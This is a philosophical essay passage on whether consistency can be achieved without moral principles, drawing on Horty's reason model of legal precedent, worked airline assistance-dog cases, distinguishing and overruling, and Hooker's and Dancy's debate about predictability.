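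Moral progress can look like drift to the people whose standards are changing. People now apply words such as "bullying" and "abuse" to more kinds of behaviour than they once did. Levari and colleagues note that some people regard this as political correctness and others as social awakening, and they take no side. Their experiments show that standards can widen merely because clear cases have become rare, but do not show that this is why standards have widened in any actual society. Someone who defined cruelty only by her grandparents' examples would avoid drift but might be wrong about how to treat children and animals.

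Generalists can reply that rules need not be so rigid. Ridge and McKeever say in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a principle can be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgment. That is true, but that judgment can drift. If the teacher's rule is "Excuse students who were too ill to work", she need not keep repeating one mistake, since she can rethink what "too ill" means. For the same reason, her standard could slip a little with every essay.

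She can reduce both risks by choosing when to change her mind. If she keeps the six-day limit during term and waits until summer to review it, she will have the whole year's essays in front of her and no student waiting for an answer. She might then notice that the students she refused at eight days had been just as ill as those she excused at five, and raise the limit to ten. The change would be as large as four of her small steps in the autumn, but this time she would know she had made it and could explain why.

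## How past decisions can bind without a stated rule

The teacher who reviews her marking every summer can learn from her old decisions, but she is free to drop any of them. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have less freedom. Much of the law there on contracts, trusts and civil wrongs comes from earlier court decisions, not legislation. In *The Concept of the Common Law*, Bray (2025) says that a judge who writes an opinion has to show that the judgment is consistent with earlier ones.

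The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people who doubt one of their own past decisions normally just think about the question again, whereas a court may have to follow a decision it believes was wrong. The common law is therefore an example of consistency built from decided cases. Whether it is also an example of consistency without principles depends on what in a past case binds later courts.

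### Rules, similarity and reasons

On one account, a court that settles a disputed point lays down a rule, and later courts have to apply it. But it is often hard to tell what the rule is. In a well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the manufacturer was liable even though she had no contract with it. The rule might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Courts seldom state their rules exactly, and even when they do, the wording does not bind later courts.

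Courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Even a lower court, which cannot overrule a higher one, may do this. If precedents are rules, distinguishing apparently lets lower courts change rules set by higher courts.

Many legal theorists accept this but say that a court may rewrite the old rule only by adding restrictions, and only if the narrower rule still gives the old result in the old case. The philosopher John Horty illustrates these conditions with a family. Jo lets nine-year-old Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine, although she has done only her homework and has not finished her dinner. The next night, Jack refuses the same request from twelve-year-old Max, who has finished neither. Jack can add a homework requirement to Jo's rule, because Emma met it, but he cannot add a dinner requirement,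 because the rule would then not have let Emma stay up.

On a second account, whether a precedent binds depends on how similar the cases are, regardless of the reasons the first court gave. A later court has to follow the precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, which means that every fact that helped that side is present again and no new fact helps the other side.

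Horty defends a third account, the reason model, which builds on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. On this account, a decision shows that some reasons have priority over others, and later courts must respect that priority. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that we should think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, not as making and changing rules.

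### How the reason model works

The model has five steps:

1. Describe each case as a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other.
2. Record who won and the reason the court gave, which must consist of one or more of the factors that favoured the winner.
3. Rank that reason above every factor, and every combination of factors, that favoured the loser in that case. Any larger set of factors on the winner's side that includes the reason also ranks above them.
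4. Combine the rankings from all the past cases.
5. Allow a decision in a new case only if adding its ranking would not put two reasons each above the other.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, applies the model to passengers who accuse an airline of discrimination because it would not let them bring an animal on board. Suppose there are two factors that favour the passenger and two that favour the airline, which is the defendant:

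- p1: the animal is the passenger's assistance dog
- p2: the passenger bought a separate ticket for it
- d1: the dog poses a safety or hygiene risk
- d2: the passenger gave no advance notice

The first case involves p1, p2 and d1. The court decides for the passenger because the animal is an assistance dog. Its decision implies that d1 ranks below p1, written d1 < p1.

A second passenger has an assistance dog that poses a similar risk, but no ticket for it, so the factors are p1 and d1. The court could decide for the airline only on the basis of d1, which would imply that p1 < d1. But the first decision ranked p1 above d1, so the court must decide for the passenger. The missing ticket does not help the airline, because the first court did not rely on the ticket.

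A third passenger has an assistance dog (p1) that poses a risk (d1), and the passenger gave no notice (d2). The court may decide for the airline because of the lack of notice. That decision would imply that p1 < d2, which does not conflict with d1 < p1, since the first court never had to compare an assistance dog with a lack of notice. The court may also decide for the passenger, but it may not decide for the airline because of the risk alone.

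The three accounts give different answers in these cases, assuming the first court's rule is that passengers with assistance dogs win and that later courts cannot narrow it.

| Factors in the new case | Strict rule | Similarity | Ranking of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, d1 | Passenger must win | Either may win | Passenger must win |
| p1, d1, d2 | Passenger must win | Either may win | Either may win, but the airline only for a reason that includes d2 |

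The similarity account leaves the first of these cases open because a passenger without a ticket has a weaker claim than the original passenger did.

### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose the third court decides for the airline because of the lack of notice. The four factors can combine in nine ways that give each side at least one factor in its favour. The decisions so far settle four of these combinations and leave five open, including whether a passenger should win if he has a ticket for an ordinary pet that poses a risk. Past decisions can therefore bind a court even though nobody has written a complete rule or has one in mind.

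Real areas of law have many more combinations of factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses a set of 26 factors, which allows more than 67 million combinations. With so many, a court that dislikes a precedent can easily find a factor that distinguishes it, especially on the similarity account. Dividing each case into separate issues makes precedents much harder to distinguish. Each issue then depends on at most five things, so no more than 32 cases would settle it, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole area.

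A generalist could say that the ranking is itself a set of principles. If d1 < p1, then any passenger whose case involves only those two factors should win, which is a general claim. Horty has also proved that two apparently different models of precedent, one based on rules that courts can narrow and the other on reasons, are equivalent.

This objection is partly right. Someone who follows the reason model ends up with general commitments, and she has to consult them. But she does not need them before she decides her first case, and each covers only cases that involve no further factor on the other side. She also does not need a theory of why assistance dogs matter more than hygiene. A particularist might accept such limited commitments if they did not depend on an assumption about factors that most particularists reject.

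### When a factor changes sides

The model assumes that each factor always favours the same side, which holists about reasons deny. Suppose a passenger bought a seat for his dog by telling the airline it was for a cello. Having bought a ticket usually helps a passenger's case, but here it may not help, and the airline could even use it against him.

Lawyers often try to turn a factor that favours one side into a point for the other. Kellogg (2016), in *The Snake and the Roundabout*, imagines a Ms Quickly who dashes into an early roundabout, before there are any rules about who gives way, and is hit by a lorry. Her barrister can cite her unblemished driving record. The lorry driver's barrister can reply that a driver with that record should have known better.

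A partial solution is to fix which side a factor favours separately for each issue, as Mullins does. The ticket could then favour the passenger on whether he had paid for the seat, and the airline on whether he had deceived it. This helps when one fact bears on two questions, but not when it can favour either side on a single question.

We could instead build the condition into the factor, so that p2 becomes "the passenger bought a ticket honestly". Atomists do the same with promises when they count the absence of threats as part of the reason. The new factor always favours the passenger, but whoever describes the cases must first realise that honesty matters. If the first court had relied on the ticket but recorded only that the passenger bought one, a later court would have to decide whether honesty had been part of its reason.

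The absence of a factor could also count as a factor for the other side. If being on a leash favours the passenger, being off it might favour the airline. Mullins finds this attractive for leashes but thinks it does not always work. In a trade secrets dispute, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant. And a court with no information about a leash cannot simply assume that there was none.

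Some legal theorists say that a precedent excludes the losing reasons instead of ranking them lower. On this view, the first court decided that the hygiene risk could not justify keeping an assistance dog off the plane, not that the risk was less important than the passenger's need for the dog. This resembles what Dancy calls disabling. But excluding the losing reasons allows exactly the same decisions as ranking them lower, and the risk still never counts in the passenger's favour.

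A holist could keep the model by treating each ranking as provisional, so that d1 < p1 would hold unless something in the new case changed how one of those factors counted. Suppose a carer was travelling with the passenger and would do everything the dog normally did. A court might say that the passenger's need for an assistance dog then gave the airline no reason to let the dog on board. The court would be distinguishing the precedent by citing the carer's presence as a disabler, not as a new reason in the airline's favour. Courts would have more ways to avoid a precedent, but they would still have to identify a relevant difference.

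Kellogg thinks holism describes only an early stage. After enough accidents, drivers would have got used to waiting before entering a roundabout, and the authorities would eventually have made this a rule. Ms Quickly's driving record and her hurry to get to church would no longer matter, which Kellogg calls the "retirement" of reasons. This is plausible for roundabouts, where drivers mainly need to know who will stop. It is less convincing for assisted suicide, another of Kellogg's examples, because a consideration that courts must ignore under a rule may still matter morally.

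Holism also raises a problem about why courts should follow precedent. *Reasons Holism and the Shared View of Precedent* argues that if the usual reasons for doing so are genuine, any of them may favour following precedent in some situations but not in others. It proposes treating them as conventional reasons. That may work for a legal system, where judges share a practice, but someone who keeps a record of her own moral verdicts may have no shared practice to appeal to.

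### Why order matters and mistakes last

The third court was free to decide either way, but its choice affects later cases. Suppose the next passenger's assistance dog poses no risk, but the passenger again gave no notice, so the factors are p1 and d2. If the third court decided for the airline because of the lack of notice, the airline must win this case too. If it decided for the passenger because of the assistance dog, it ranked d2 below p1, so the passenger must win. The result therefore depends on which judge heard the earlier case.

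Even if the court had only followed the first decision and ruled for the passenger, it would have changed the law, because later courts could no longer have used a lack of notice to distinguish the first decision. Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon noticed this effect. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) adds that following a precedent can settle open cases but cannot reverse an outcome that earlier cases already required.

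This stability is a problem if the early decisions are bad. The common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, more and more people recognised that the doctrine was objectionable. Nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together, but English courts did not abandon it until 1991.

The Stanford entry on precedent rejects the argument that courts must repeat such mistakes to treat like cases alike. If a court treated the first person too harshly, that is no reason to do the same to the next. If it was too lenient, the first person was lucky, but nobody else has a right to the same leniency.

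Consistency is a better reason to follow a decision when the first court could reasonably have gone either way. Suppose someone innocently buys stolen goods and the original owner wants them back. Both are blameless, and legal systems differ about who should keep the goods. Once a court has chosen, it would be unfair to choose differently for the next buyer without a reason.

A case-by-case judge could treat her own past verdicts the same way. If her reasons didn't settle a question, she should usually stand by her earlier answer, at least if other people are affected. But if she now thinks she was wrong, consistency alone gives her no reason to repeat the mistake.

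### Distinguishing and overruling

Courts have two main ways to avoid following an unwelcome precedent. They can distinguish it, which leaves the old decision in place and adds to the ranking. The third court did this if it ranked a lack of notice above an assistance dog. Courts can also overrule the precedent, which removes the old decision and everything it implied about the ranking.

A court should not distinguish a precedent on grounds that imply it was wrong. Suppose a court has ruled that someone who received trust property without paying for it must give it back, even though she did not know that the trustee had no right to transfer it. A later recipient got trust property in the same way but has used it as security for a loan. The court can let her keep it, because she relied on having it and would be worse off than the first recipient if she had to return it. But if the only difference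 is that the first case involved jewellery and the second land, and this makes neither person's claim stronger, the court has to follow the precedent or overrule it.

To overrule an earlier decision, a court must conclude that the decision was wrong, and usually something more, such as that it was clearly wrong. Courts generally cannot overrule higher courts. Overruling a decision normally changes the law for the past as well as the future, so the court cannot treat the old decision as having been right at the time.

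Mullins discusses a third method, in which a court reinterprets a precedent more narrowly. Suppose a court let a dog on board because it was an assistance dog, and the dog was also on a leash. A later court faces an assistance dog without a leash and says that the first decision was about assistance dogs on leashes. The first court's decision still stands, but the reason it gave no longer binds anyone. Horty considers this a form of overruling. Mullins agrees but calls it constrained, because the later court cannot change the facts or the outcome of the first case.

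If courts could do this whenever they liked, they could reduce every precedent to its facts. Mullins proves that the reason model would then allow exactly the same decisions as the similarity account, so the reasons courts gave would add no formal constraint. Mullins suggests that those reasons may still constrain courts informally, because once other courts have accepted one reading of a case, a different reading is harder to defend.

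Sometimes courts have to give up a decision because earlier decisions contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins a trade-secrets case and another plaintiff with a stronger case loses. The first decision then requires a third case to go to the plaintiff, while the second requires it to go to the defendant. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the order of the cases and the hierarchy of the courts to such a model. A decision then does not bind later courts if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the judges made it unaware of a precedent they should have followed.

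An individual judging moral questions has no higher court. She can overrule herself at any time, and if she does so whenever an old verdict is inconvenient, her record does not constrain her. She could instead follow the courts' stricter standard and keep an old verdict unless she can say what was wrong with it. When she does overturn one, she should also accept what that means for the people she has already judged. If the teacher decides that her rule about late essays was too strict, she should admit that she was unfair to the students she refused, and raise their marks if she still can.

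### Can other people rely on her?

The most practical reason for following precedent is that it helps people predict what courts will do. Brad Hooker worries about particularists for a similar reason, arguing that other people cannot rely on someone who has no principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, losing goods that only principles can secure would be, in Hooker's word, "bad" about particularism.

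Suppose a woman has promised to lend a friend her car on Saturday, and the friend is wondering whether to cancel his hire car. If he knows she accepts a principle that promises always count, he can expect her to give this one some weight on Saturday, but he cannot be sure of that if he knows only that she judges each case on its own.

Dancy replies that people can be predictable case by case. The friend may have known her for years and be confident that she will not let him down over a trip to the coast. This seems right about friends. He would not learn much more from Ross's principles, which imply that her promise counts but not whether it will outweigh her other plans. But Dancy's reply helps less with strangers, who may have to rely on her without knowing her character.

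A record of her decisions would give strangers some of the information her friends have. If she has kept several promises to her own disadvantage and explained why, someone who has never met her can estimate what she will do next. Lawyers also use past decisions to advise their clients, even when no rule settles the matter.

But Hooker could point out that a person's record of past decisions does not commit her to deciding the same way again. A company that orders stationery from one supplier in January gives that supplier no right to expect another order in June. Past cases do not constrain Dancy's particularist, so she could depart from her record without identifying a relevant difference. Under the reason model, however, someone who has put a promise before a trip to the coast must do so again unless the new case includes something that justifies a different decision, or she is prepared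 to say that she was wrong before.

A record of past decisions meets much of Hooker's worry, but only if the decision-maker treats her record as binding and other people can find out what is in it. Her friend can then cancel his hired car with some confidence, although she might still find a good reason to treat his case differently from earlier ones. When people have to rely on strangers immediately, a record is a poor substitute for a rule. A driver approaching a roundabout has no time to find out how the other drivers have behaved, and needs to know that they will all give way.
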